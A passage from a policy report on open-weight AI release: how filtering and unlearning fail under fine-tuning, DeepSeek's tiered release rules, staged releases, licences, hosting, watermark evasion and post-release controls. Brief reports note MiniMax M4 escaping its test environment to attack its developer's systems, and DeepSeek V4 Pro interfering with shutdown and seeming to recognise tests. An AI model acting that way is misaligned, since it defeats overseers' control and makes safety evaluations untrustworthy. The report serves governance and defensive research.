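Circuit breaking is still useful as a second layer. It stopped models from using dangerous information in the prompt, which filtering cannot do, and the two together withstood a wider range of attacks than either alone. No combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text.

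### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. If it works, developers could remove a dangerous ability they find in a finished model without repeating months of training. The most common method in durability tests is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). RMU pushes the model's internal numbers toward a random pattern when the model processes text on the unwanted subject, and keeps them close to their original values for other text.

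RMU looks very effective until someone tampers with the model. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, compared it with other safeguards, again using medicine as the stand-in. They first measured each model's loss on medical questions, where a higher loss means that the model gives the right answer a lower probability. Then they counted how many tokens of medical papers it took before the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results for models with about 1 billion parameters:

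| Safeguard | Increase in loss on medical questions, before tampering | Fine-tuning needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering words and phrases | 3.04 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pre-training | 4.09 | 2.09 million tokens |

Adding RMU to the filter raised the amount of fine-tuning needed to undo the safeguards by only 50,000 tokens, even though RMU has the best result of the four safeguards in the middle column. Rathi and Radford saw the same pattern in their largest models, where undoing RMU took one-thirteenth as much fine-tuning as undoing the removal of medical words and phrases from the training data.

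The last row shows the method that Glarou and Jaggi propose. After every 50 ordinary steps of pre-training, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the medical documents they had filtered out. Undoing this took 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering alone, compared with three times in their smallest model, and the model lost little general ability. This suggests that suppression lasts longer when it happens during pre-training. However, even this result, the best in the table, can be undone by fine-tuning on 2.09 million tokens, only about 0.01 per cent of the text used to train the model.

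These figures are far smaller than the 300 million tokens that O'Brien's models withstood, but the two studies used different measures. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model could predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered one, which it can partly do by learning the papers' style and vocabulary. O'Brien's study tested hard factual questions, which a model can't answer without knowing the facts themselves. The token counts are therefore useful for ranking safeguards within a study but not between studies.

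Proud and Fram studied why unlearning fails, using harmless facts and skills in public models. They work for Reflection, which develops open models and would benefit from a method that worked, so their negative results are more believable. In one experiment, they trained models to hide geographical facts, and the models refused all 159 test questions. But when asked to say yes or no to a few candidate answers, the models still picked the right one 91 per cent of the time when it was on the list, compared with 96 per cent for a model without this training. An attacker would have gained little, because the weaker model that supplied the candidates did about as well overall by itself. Still, a test that counted only refusals would not have detected that the models retained the facts.

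They also tried to make a model forget the programming language Perl without harming its skill in two others, Python and Bash. Changing the whole network was hard to control. In one run, the share of Perl problems solved fell from 46 to 11 per cent within six training steps, and many runs damaged Bash before they had removed enough Perl. Changing a single layer was much more selective and met the targets in all five runs, but all five models regained at least half of their lost skill after fine-tuning on eight examples. No method in the study was both selective and durable.

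### Removing hacking skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has tried data removal on a much larger model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during the later stages of training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the increase to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version meant for release but kept ordinary coding tasks.

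Moonshot then ran an in-house test on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three tries to make the target run code of the attacker's choice. A version trained with the security data solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that Moonshot measured a score of 85.7 per cent for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

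Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have scored 57 points higher than K3. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. It also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but this offers little protection when an attacker can move on to another flaw. Martin reported that the released version matched Mythos 5 in the British tests.

The most obvious explanation is that hacking and programming share most of their skills. Programmers have to understand how code goes wrong to repair a flaw, and attackers have to understand the same thing to exploit it. A model can learn this from general coding tasks that don't mention security. If researchers struggle to separate Perl from Bash, they are likely to find it even harder to separate attack from defence.

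The timing of the removal may also have mattered. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so the removal could not affect what K3 had already learned in pre-training. O'Brien's models had the filter from the start. A new pre-training run without security material might have cut the score further, but it would have cost far more and perhaps done more damage to useful coding. Moonshot's comparison cannot separate the two explanations, and it measures the model as released, before anyone has fine-tuned it on the missing material.

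Moonshot aimed only to avoid extending what freely available models can do in cyberattacks, and it argued that defenders also need capable models, for example to check old code that seldom gets a security review. Even so, few developers publish a comparison with and without such data, and the result is more useful than a general assurance that the company filtered its training set.

### What filtering can and cannot remove

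Filtering seems to work best on knowledge that is precise and appears in a small share of documents. For example, a model cannot infer the details of an unusual laboratory technique from everyday text. Filtering seems to work less well on toxic language, which a model can produce by combining ordinary words and attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, which were trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. Other studies found that the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate through prompts. Filtering is also likely to be less effective against a model's tendency to comply with harmful requests, because complying requires no special knowledge.

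Filtering has a mixed record even in science. Casper and colleagues conclude in their review that filtering a whole field of science or engineering can produce a lasting safeguard, while filtering narrower scientific topics has not. They also cite OpenAI's finding that the filtering applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. OpenAI's method might be the cause, but developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they chose it, so outsiders cannot easily compare failed attempts with successful ones.

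### Why no method gives a guarantee

A guarantee would have to cover every attack that an opponent can afford. Proud and Fram write the requirement as two conditions, which in simplified form are:

highest score on the dangerous skill, over all attacks within budget *B* and all ways of asking ≤ τ

loss of useful ability ≤ ε

Here τ is the highest dangerous score the developer will accept, and ε is the largest acceptable loss elsewhere. Researchers can try only some of the attacks, so the highest score they find may be lower than the true maximum.

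*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses a small experiment to show that a single test can be misleading. The researchers took a model that sorted news articles into four topics and disabled part of it, so that its output contained no information about the topic. They made 14 versions with identical outputs but different hidden numbers. One of these numbers, *s*, changed how fast the model relearned. For any *s* above zero, fine-tuning at a given speed setting had the same effect as fine-tuning the original version at *s*² times that setting. With *s* at 0.01, recovery would be 10,000 times slower at the same setting, and the model would look very durable in a test that used only that setting. For this reason, Glarou and Jaggi give their simulated attacker whichever settings work fastest against each model.

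Developers also need to test the exact file they publish. They usually train at higher precision than they release, and rounding can wipe out small changes to the weights. In early experiments by Proud and Fram, two unlearning methods reduced a model's ability to predict correct Perl code, but the reduction was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copy than in the version still in training. Proud and Fram also cite a study in which converting weights to 4 bits, the format DeepSeek uses for most of V4 Pro, restored information that unlearning had suppressed.

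The first condition must also limit the attacker's budget, since an attacker with enough money could train a new model from scratch. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and that developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. How burdensome it must be depends on the attacker. Having to collect a few million tokens of expert text may stop an impatient amateur, but a government laboratory probably has the documents already.

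## How should a developer decide whether to release weights?

Developers have no common standard for this decision. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 mainly compares a new model with existing ones. A framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published a month earlier starts from the harm a release could do and how well society could cope with it. Both favour opening access to riskier models in steps and leave the final decision to the developer. DeepSeek's rule is easier to apply, but it becomes more permissive whenever someone publishes a stronger model.

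### DeepSeek's policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it manages four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation (persuading or deceiving people on a large scale) and loss of control. The summary was gone from the company's website a day later. Later reports, including *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) from the state-run Global Times, still treat the policy as current.

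DeepSeek intends to keep publishing weights, but a model now needs separate approvals for the hosted service and for download. Before publishing the weights, the company switches off its external guardrails and retests the model in all four areas, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports.

According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, the evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the release channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The second question distinguishes a model that tends to deceive people from one that is merely able to. For downloadable weights, the first question matters more than the second, because anyone who has the weights can change the model's tendencies by fine-tuning it.

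DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model available at the time and with the leading closed models, and gives it a level in each risk area:

| Level | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard assessment, including the tests without guardrails |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
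| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is an outcome that DeepSeek would never accept, and the analysis estimates how close the model comes to it. For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that still work after release, which in practice means those built into the weights. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability.

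DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. They come from the management, safety, legal, policy, models, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策* (2026) from Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. The teams that evaluate a model must be independent of those that manage its release. DeepSeek promises that each model card will confirm that the model was assessed, summarise the results and explain why the model was published.

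The policy's safeguards for open releases include licence and acceptable-use terms that cover the identified harms, but DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict how a model is used. Stricter terms might not help much. Meta's licence for its Llama models banned military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly used the models for military work anyway.

### An invented model

Suppose a developer following DeepSeek's rules scores dangerous capability from 0 to 100 in each area. The scale is only for illustration, since DeepSeek uses expert judgement instead.

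| Risk area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Closed frontier | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 84 | 70 | 82 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 41 | 55 | 78 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 63 | 63 | 75 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 35 | 40 | 60 | L1 |

For chemistry, biology and loss of control, more capable models are already available to download, so the standard procedure is enough. For manipulation, the new model ties with the best open-weight model, which counts as L2, so the developer must carry out a red-line analysis and get the committee's approval. For cyberattacks, the model is slightly ahead of the best closed models, so the developer cannot publish the weights unless the analysis shows a safety margin. This condition applies to the whole model because all its abilities are in the same weights.

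DeepSeek assigns levels by area and ignores overall rankings because an average can hide a problem in one area. The new model averages 56, one point below the open-weight reference average of 57, so it would have passed as L1 if judged by its average.

The developer could still offer the model as a hosted service if it passes that separate assessment with filters on. It could also train a version with less hacking skill. If that brought the cyber score down to 76, the model would be at L2 and the committee could approve it. That may be hard, because Moonshot gained little by removing security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's later training.

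DeepSeek's own flagship, V4 Pro, would probably face few obstacles to release. In Concordia AI's tests, its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight models in every risk area, which would put it at L1 in all of them. The stricter levels will matter to DeepSeek only when it again leads other open-weight developers in at least one area.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

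The framework by Tse and colleagues applies only to models whose risky capabilities approach or match the frontier. It uses red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines for early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. Both come from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose red-line categories DeepSeek's policy also cites. To adapt the lines to open release, the developer considers four dimensions:

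- **Deployment environment** is where people run the model and under whose oversight. A downloaded model may end up in a hospital, a bank or an unregulated private project.
- **Threat source** is who or what could cause the harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users with published tricks, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams, and well-funded groups with resources like those of the developer itself.
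- **Enabling capability** is what the model makes possible without added safeguards. For open weights, this means the most that a well-funded attacker could get out of them by fine-tuning.
- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through good cybersecurity or DNA suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth how much of it society can absorb. Tse and colleagues recommend a single judgement across all four rather than a pass mark for each. Their reasoning implies that the same capability becomes unacceptably risky at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a closed one. If the invented model, with its cyber score of 84, were offered as a hosted service, the developer could check customers and close the accounts of those who misuse it, whereas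 a download would reach all four groups of attackers at once.

The judgement places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone strips the safeguards or fine-tunes the model for harm | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take further measures | Restrict access or release in stages |
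| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate again |

Tse and colleagues consider it necessary to fine-tune the model as an attacker would and then measure its capabilities, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This goes further than DeepSeek's policy of testing the model with external guardrails switched off. DeepSeek's test shows what an ordinary self-hosting user would get, but it leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so it could miss a dangerous ability that those refusals hide.

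Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change in the training data, later training, design, tools or form of release. DeepSeek's July update of V4 Flash, for example, improved the model's software engineering so much that a safety assessment of the April version would have been little help in judging the new one.

Societal resilience is the hardest dimension to apply. Tse and colleagues accept that a release may be tolerable in one society and not in another, but published weights reach every country at once. The framework doesn't settle whether a developer should judge by the least prepared country, which might rule out nearly every capable model, or by an average, which would leave some countries with more risk than they can handle.

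### Should loss of control count?

DeepSeek assesses loss of control for every model. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of risks because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse, though they say they will add it if such evidence appears. The red lines they adopt still include loss of control, so their position is closer to DeepSeek's than the omission suggests.

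It seems better to include loss of control in the decision, because testing for it takes little effort compared with the harm a published model could do if it turned out to be hard to stop. A reasonable argument for leaving it out is that a model inclined to resist shutdown has the same inclination on DeepSeek's servers as on a hospital's. But in Concordia AI's own tests, V4 Pro interfered with its shutdown much less often with guardrails than without. If that difference holds outside the laboratory, open release makes the problem worse, because users can run the model without guardrails. The evidence is weak, because the model often seemed to recognise the tests.

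### Options between open and closed

A year before these documents appeared, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, proposed that openness should increase with demonstrated safety. They work at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. Their proposal has no numbered levels, but it amounts to four options:

| Option | Who holds the weights | Can the developer end access later? |
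|---|---|---|
| Open download | Anyone | No |
| Verified access | Researchers whose credentials the developer has checked | Only if every recipient cooperates |
| Sandbox | The developer or a trusted host, which lets others experiment with the model | Yes |
| Withheld | The developer | Outsiders have no access |

Özcan and colleagues expect open download to remain suitable for most models. Verified access is for models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. It follows the example of medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give data only to approved researchers who meet security standards.

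Verified access lets researchers study a model's internal calculations and fine-tune it, which is much of what they want from open weights. But such limits are hard to enforce, as with Meta's first LLaMA model, and one careless or dishonest recipient can make the weights public for good. A sandbox avoids this risk because the weights never leave the host. However, researchers then depend on the host to keep the model running, and a hospital cannot use it for patient records that must stay on site.

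Özcan and colleagues also set a higher burden of proof than DeepSeek does. They would allow release only if the developer can show that it is safe, and they accept that some future models may never qualify. DeepSeek requires only the standard assessment for an L1 model. Özcan and colleagues' rule is more cautious, but current tests are much better at finding dangers than at ruling them out. Its effect therefore depends on how much evidence is enough, which they leave to standards that AI safety institutes and other experts have yet to write.

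### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps and checks for problems before each new step. It can stop or go back at any point until it publishes the weights. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way in August 2026, citing the risk of misuse. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then gave more people access, including through its API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

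MiniMax, another Chinese developer, is going through a similar process. According to TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, a page on a software listings site, the company launched its M4 model as a hosted service on 3 December 2026 and plans to publish the weights after internal and outside safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks. The public version has weaker cybersecurity abilities, and only approved research institutions will get the stronger one.

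MiniMax has good reason to delay releasing M4's weights. Ma reports that the company found M4 had broken published encryption schemes with no previously reported breaks, discovered serious unknown flaws in widely used software, and combined several flaws to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems. Even a few weeks' delay would give the software's maintainers some time to fix the flaws.

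Hosting a model before releasing its weights may reveal that customers are using it for fraud or that it gives bad medical advice. It can't show what attackers will do with the weights, because they don't have them yet and the guardrails are still on. Hosted use can therefore supplement hostile fine-tuning tests but can't replace them. A developer could also delay the release mainly to sell access. The published reasons and test results would help outsiders judge whether the delay was mainly for safety.

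### A moving bar

DeepSeek's levels depend on other developers' models, so a model's level can change without any change to the model. Suppose the developer of the invented model publishes the reduced version, which raises the highest cyber score among open-weight models from 70 to 76. A later model that scores 75 would be at L1. Before that release, it would have been at L2 and needed the committee's approval.

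The upper limit also moves. If a closed laboratory launches a hosted model that scores 90, the original version of the invented model, at 84, falls from L3 to L2 even though it is as dangerous as before. This can happen without anyone publishing weights.

MiniMax M4 may soon provide a real example. *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026) summarises the company's own comparison, in which M4 leads open-weight models on 27 of 30 benchmarks and Kimi K3.1 Pro leads on the other three. These benchmarks measure general ability more than danger, and some comparisons use different methods for different models. But if M4 is also ahead in cyber capability, publishing its weights would allow a more capable DeepSeek model to fit within L1.

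There is a good case for a moving bar because it tracks marginal risk. Once attackers can download a model that scores 76, withholding one that scores 75 protects hardly anyone and deprives researchers and hospitals of a useful tool. At L2 and L3, the red-line analysis also sets a limit that does not depend on other models.

The weakness is at L1, where the policy does not require a red-line analysis. A model just behind the strongest open-weight model faces only the standard assessment, however capable the leading model has become through successive releases. DeepSeek tries to account for this by recording cumulative contribution when it estimates a risk, alongside severity, likelihood, uncertainty and marginal contribution. This should show how successive releases add up, but it can only prevent harm if a high enough total stops a release, and ChinaTechNews notes that the policy sets no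 fixed numerical limits. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review whether the accumulated risk should change the threshold. DeepSeek could do this by carrying out a red-line analysis of the strongest open-weight model each time a new one takes the lead, whoever made it. If that model was already too close to a red line, being slightly weaker would no longer be enough to qualify another model for L1.

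### A margin without a number

DeepSeek may publish an L3 model if the remaining risk is below the red line by a safety margin that the company has documented internally. It has not said how large the margin must be or committed to publishing the full analysis.

Suppose, in another invented example, that the red line is a 5 per cent chance that a release contributes to a serious attack. The evaluators' best estimate is 2 per cent, but anything from 1 to 6 per cent is plausible. The margin is three percentage points if measured from the best estimate, but there is no margin if it is measured from the top of the range. DeepSeek's evaluators have to record their uncertainty, but an outsider can't tell whether the committee would use the best estimate or the top of the range.

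DeepSeek may have good reasons to keep the details private, since a full account of what a model does best in a cyberattack would also help attackers. But it could publish the size of the margin and the method of calculation, and show the rest to an outside auditor.

It would also help if someone outside DeepSeek checked the decision. The committee is made up of DeepSeek staff, including people from the product team, who presumably want the model released. Separating the evaluators from the release teams helps, but both work for the same company. Yicai doubts that companies will keep strictly to their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests. 智东西 likewise thinks DeepSeek should be judged by whether it keeps running the tests without guardrails and how it quantifies the margin.

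DeepSeek has accepted outside scrutiny before, but Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro came months after the weights were public. The policy provides for outside results in the model card but gives no outsider a veto. Tse and colleagues recommend an independent audit for any open release that exceeds the closed frontier. Özcan and colleagues point to the UK AI Security Institute's "safety case" approach, in which a developer makes precise claims about a model's safety and links each one to evidence. An outsider can then dispute a particular step, which is hard to do with a general assurance that the margin is sufficient.

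### What other developers disclose

DeepSeek's policy is unusually specific about open weights. Other developers have mostly disclosed what they did for a particular model:

| Developer | What is known about its release decisions |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | Reportedly has new restrictions to curb misuse; released a small model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, in early December 2026 |
| Tencent | Reportedly has new restrictions to curb misuse; Fangcun AI helped it test Hy4 before release |
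| Moonshot | Removed security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's later training and published scores with and without it |
| Meta | Has a safety framework, but published no assessment of Llama 4 against it |
| OpenAI | Fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm, compared it with the company's own danger threshold and published the results |

The reports about Alibaba and Tencent are too general to compare with DeepSeek's levels. Ma mentions the restrictions without describing them, and TechNode reported only the release of the small Qwen4 model. The evidence published by Moonshot and OpenAI is the most useful because outsiders can see what the companies tested and dispute the conclusions, but neither study sets a rule for the next model.

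The entry for Meta describes its framework as of mid-2025, when Özcan and colleagues found that it included no commitment to disclose results. Meta has since published a second version, which, according to Tse and colleagues, acknowledges that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are still underdeveloped.

These differences can lead companies to opposite decisions about similar models. In May 2025, Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Opus 4, a closed model, because of concerns about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. That month DeepSeek published an update of R1, and by July the update had outscored Opus 4 on a general capability index. A general index does not measure weapons knowledge, so the score does not show that R1 was as dangerous. But DeepSeek had no published release policy at the time, and outsiders could not tell whether it had considered this danger.

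## What can still be done once weights are public?

After a release, many organisations can still make a model harder to find, run or misuse, but none can reach every copy. Companies that run the model for customers have the most direct control, because they can filter requests and close accounts. Licences, corrected versions and content labels work mainly on people willing to cooperate. The best protection against everyone else is to fix the weaknesses they would attack, and defenders may have only a few months to do it.

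### Licences

DeepSeek released V4 under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict how the model is used, so the company has no use restrictions to enforce. Its V3 licence listed forbidden uses. CEPA, an American think tank, points out that the list didn't ban using the model in law enforcement, justice or asylum decisions, though such licences commonly do. CEPA also warns that disputes over Chinese developers' terms would go to Chinese courts.

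*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Only 21.2 per cent had a model card that referred to an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do. Permissive licences such as MIT covered 61.4 per cent of the 500 models.

When a licence restricts use, only the developer can sue, and it faces several obstacles. These are copyright licences, but copyright requires a human author, and no court has settled whether weights qualify. A separate use policy binds only people who agreed to it, and US courts are sceptical of terms that users could find only by following a link. Alibaba's policy for Qwen is even weaker because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) also argues that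 a developer cannot sue someone who got the model from another user, and that the other user has no duty to sue either.

A termination clause ends a user's permission to use the model if they break the license terms. But the weights stay on the user's computer, and the developer still has to discover the breach and go to court to enforce the license.

Licence restrictions also tend to disappear as people build on a model. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced models into 140,000 software projects and found that 35.5 per cent of the steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences written specifically for AI, which prohibit uses such as surveillance, survived only 4.2 per cent of such steps. It advises developers who need their terms followed to sign contracts or control who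 can download the model.

Licences influence established companies, which employ lawyers and have assets to lose. Moonshot requires large commercial users of Kimi K3 to buy a licence, according to *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026). The requirement may well bring in revenue, but it won't stop criminals from using the model.

### Sites that host the downloads

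Hugging Face can delete a model, suspend the account that uploaded it, or make users accept conditions before they download. Its policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. But a model that doesn't refuse requests is not necessarily designed for any of these, and Hugging Face has not made clear which of these models it forbids. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for cyberattacks but left similar ones online, and did not explain the difference. In July the site had more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed.

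Unclear rules are only part of the problem. The campaign group AI Forensics found that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Casper and colleagues note that hosting sites struggle to find the models that break their rules because there are so many to check.

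Deleting one upload of a model rarely makes the model unavailable. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed, published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 per original. Most people who make the originals don't make the copies, so deleting an original leaves copies in other accounts and on other sites.

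However, three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies. One of them, which made 11 per cent, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. Acting against a few such accounts would probably do more than acting against each original model, at least until others started making the copies.

Users can also move models before a ban takes effect. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised to copy the models to Hugging Face first. ModelScope, the main Chinese download site, doesn't have to follow Hugging Face's decisions. China's government has blocked Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reported, so users there already rely on other sources.

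Removing a model from download services still matters because it makes the model less convenient to obtain. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended models without safeguards, and classified a quarter as explicitly malicious. Of the 1,643 projects, 43 per cent mentioned Ollama, a program that installs a model with one command, while only 14 per cent mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. New projects multiplied as Ollama matured, before the supply of models without safeguards surged. If Ollama stopped listing a model, casual users might well give up, though a skilled attacker would not.

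### Companies that run the model for others

A company that hosts an open model can check its customers, filter requests, keep logs and close accounts, much as the operator of a closed model can.

Logging every conversation would expose confidential work, including patients' records. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes a narrower method, in which an automated filter looks for particular kinds of misuse and the host keeps and inspects a log only if the filter finds a match. The filter has to be precise, or the host will read the logs of many innocent customers.

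These checks protect the public only if the host wants to make them. 10a Labs describes a commercial service that commissioned a model that rarely refuses requests and sells access to it. If one host turns a customer away, the customer can try such a service or rent hardware instead.

### Companies that rent out computing power

When customers run a model on rented processors, the cloud company knows who pays and how much computing power each customer uses. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* points out that the company can also restrict or cut off access at any stage. A seller of processors has no such control after the sale.

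The cloud company usually can't see what the customer asks the model. Checking this without exposing the customer's data might require advances in confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on it. The company could look for unusual patterns of use, but eight processors running a language model look much the same whether the customer is translating contracts or attacking a bank. Cutting off access therefore works best after a victim, the police or another company has identified the customer.

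*Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal by Egan and Heim that the US government require cloud companies to verify customers who develop advanced AI. It also gives the main objection, that people who use open-weight models don't have to rely on a few large cloud companies. The models in 10a Labs' data support this objection, since 41 per cent had between 3 and 8 billion parameters and could run on a good laptop.

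### App stores and software vendors

Many people unknowingly use an open model through a product built on it, and the vendor can replace that model for all its customers in one update. Cursor, a programming tool owned by SpaceX, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company behind Cursor told two congressional committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. The company cited geopolitical risk, but it could respond to a fault in a model in the same way.

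An app store can likewise remove an app that makes sexual images of real people, and a messaging service can close an account that offers the same thing through a chatbot. 10a Labs found 110 projects that connected models without safeguards to Telegram. Closing such accounts cuts off people who lack the skill to run a model, but the developer of the app keeps the weights and can start again elsewhere.

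### The user and the corrected version

Only the organisation hosting a copy of the model can update it, so it has to hear about a corrected version, test it and install it. Some organisations will have good reasons to wait. A hospital may have validated the old version for a particular task, and anyone who fine-tuned the old weights has to redo that work on the new ones.

Some organisations won't know that the warning applies to them. Chae and colleagues found that model cards often don't disclose which other models influenced a model's training, so a buyer may not know that its model derives from a faulty one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7 per cent of downloads went to models at least two modifications removed from the original.

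### Why content labels fail on self-hosted models

Several governments and companies want AI-generated text and images to carry a hidden mark, or watermark. In one common design for text, the program that runs the model uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two halves and slightly favours one half, called green. A person without the key notices nothing. Someone with it can count the green tokens, *g*, in a text of *T* tokens and calculate

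z = (g − T ÷ 2) ÷ (√T ÷ 2)

Ordinary text should be about half green, which gives a z near zero. If 260 of 400 tokens are green, z is 6, which would happen by chance roughly once in a billion texts.

A watermark added while the program picks tokens isn't in the weights, so a self-hosting user can avoid it by picking tokens in the normal way. Developers can also train a watermark into the weights, but Casper and colleagues cite tests in which common changes, such as fine-tuning or storing the weights in fewer bits, made such marks undetectable. De Gregorio concludes that labelling duties belong with the applications that people use, not with the model. An honest news app can then label its text, but a propagandist running the same model at home will not, so readers can't tell from a missing label whether a model wrote the text.

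### Tracing a model and reporting incidents

Researchers can often work out which model a file descends from. Fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, so a statistical test can show whether two sets of weights probably came from separate training runs. The results could help a developer enforce its licence or a hosting site find copies of a faulty model.

Mapping a whole collection of *n* models may require comparing every pair, or n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 comparisons, which is about 6 million for 10a Labs' 3,471 originals. Finding the descendants of one known model takes only 3,471 comparisons. Casper and colleagues warn that current methods work poorly on models merged from several parents, models trained on another model's answers, and models whose origin someone has deliberately hidden. They reviewed documents for 16 model families and found no mention of work on provenance, though some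 developers may do it without reporting it.

Tracing a model also requires its weights file. After a cyberattack, investigators usually have the attacker's code and messages but not the weights that produced them. They learn more from other evidence, such as payment records or a hosting account.

Incident reports help people notice patterns that no single victim can see. The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, records the AI Forensics findings. The monitor relies on published articles, so it misses attacks that nobody writes about. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers also watch for abuse of similar hosted models, whose operators have logs, and share early warnings. A report is useful only if it reaches someone who can block an account or repair a program.

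### Repairing software before open models catch up

Open models trail closed ones in cybersecurity by months, and AISI treats this gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

Anthropic began the largest known attempt, Project Glasswing, in April 2026. It gave about 50 partners early access to Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public because no company had strong enough safeguards against misuse. Within weeks, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

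Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects, and the figures for May show where the work piled up:

| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

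The rows don't form a strict sequence, because Anthropic reported some flaws at the maintainers' request without checking them first. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. It was also early, since finders usually allow 90 days before they publish a flaw.

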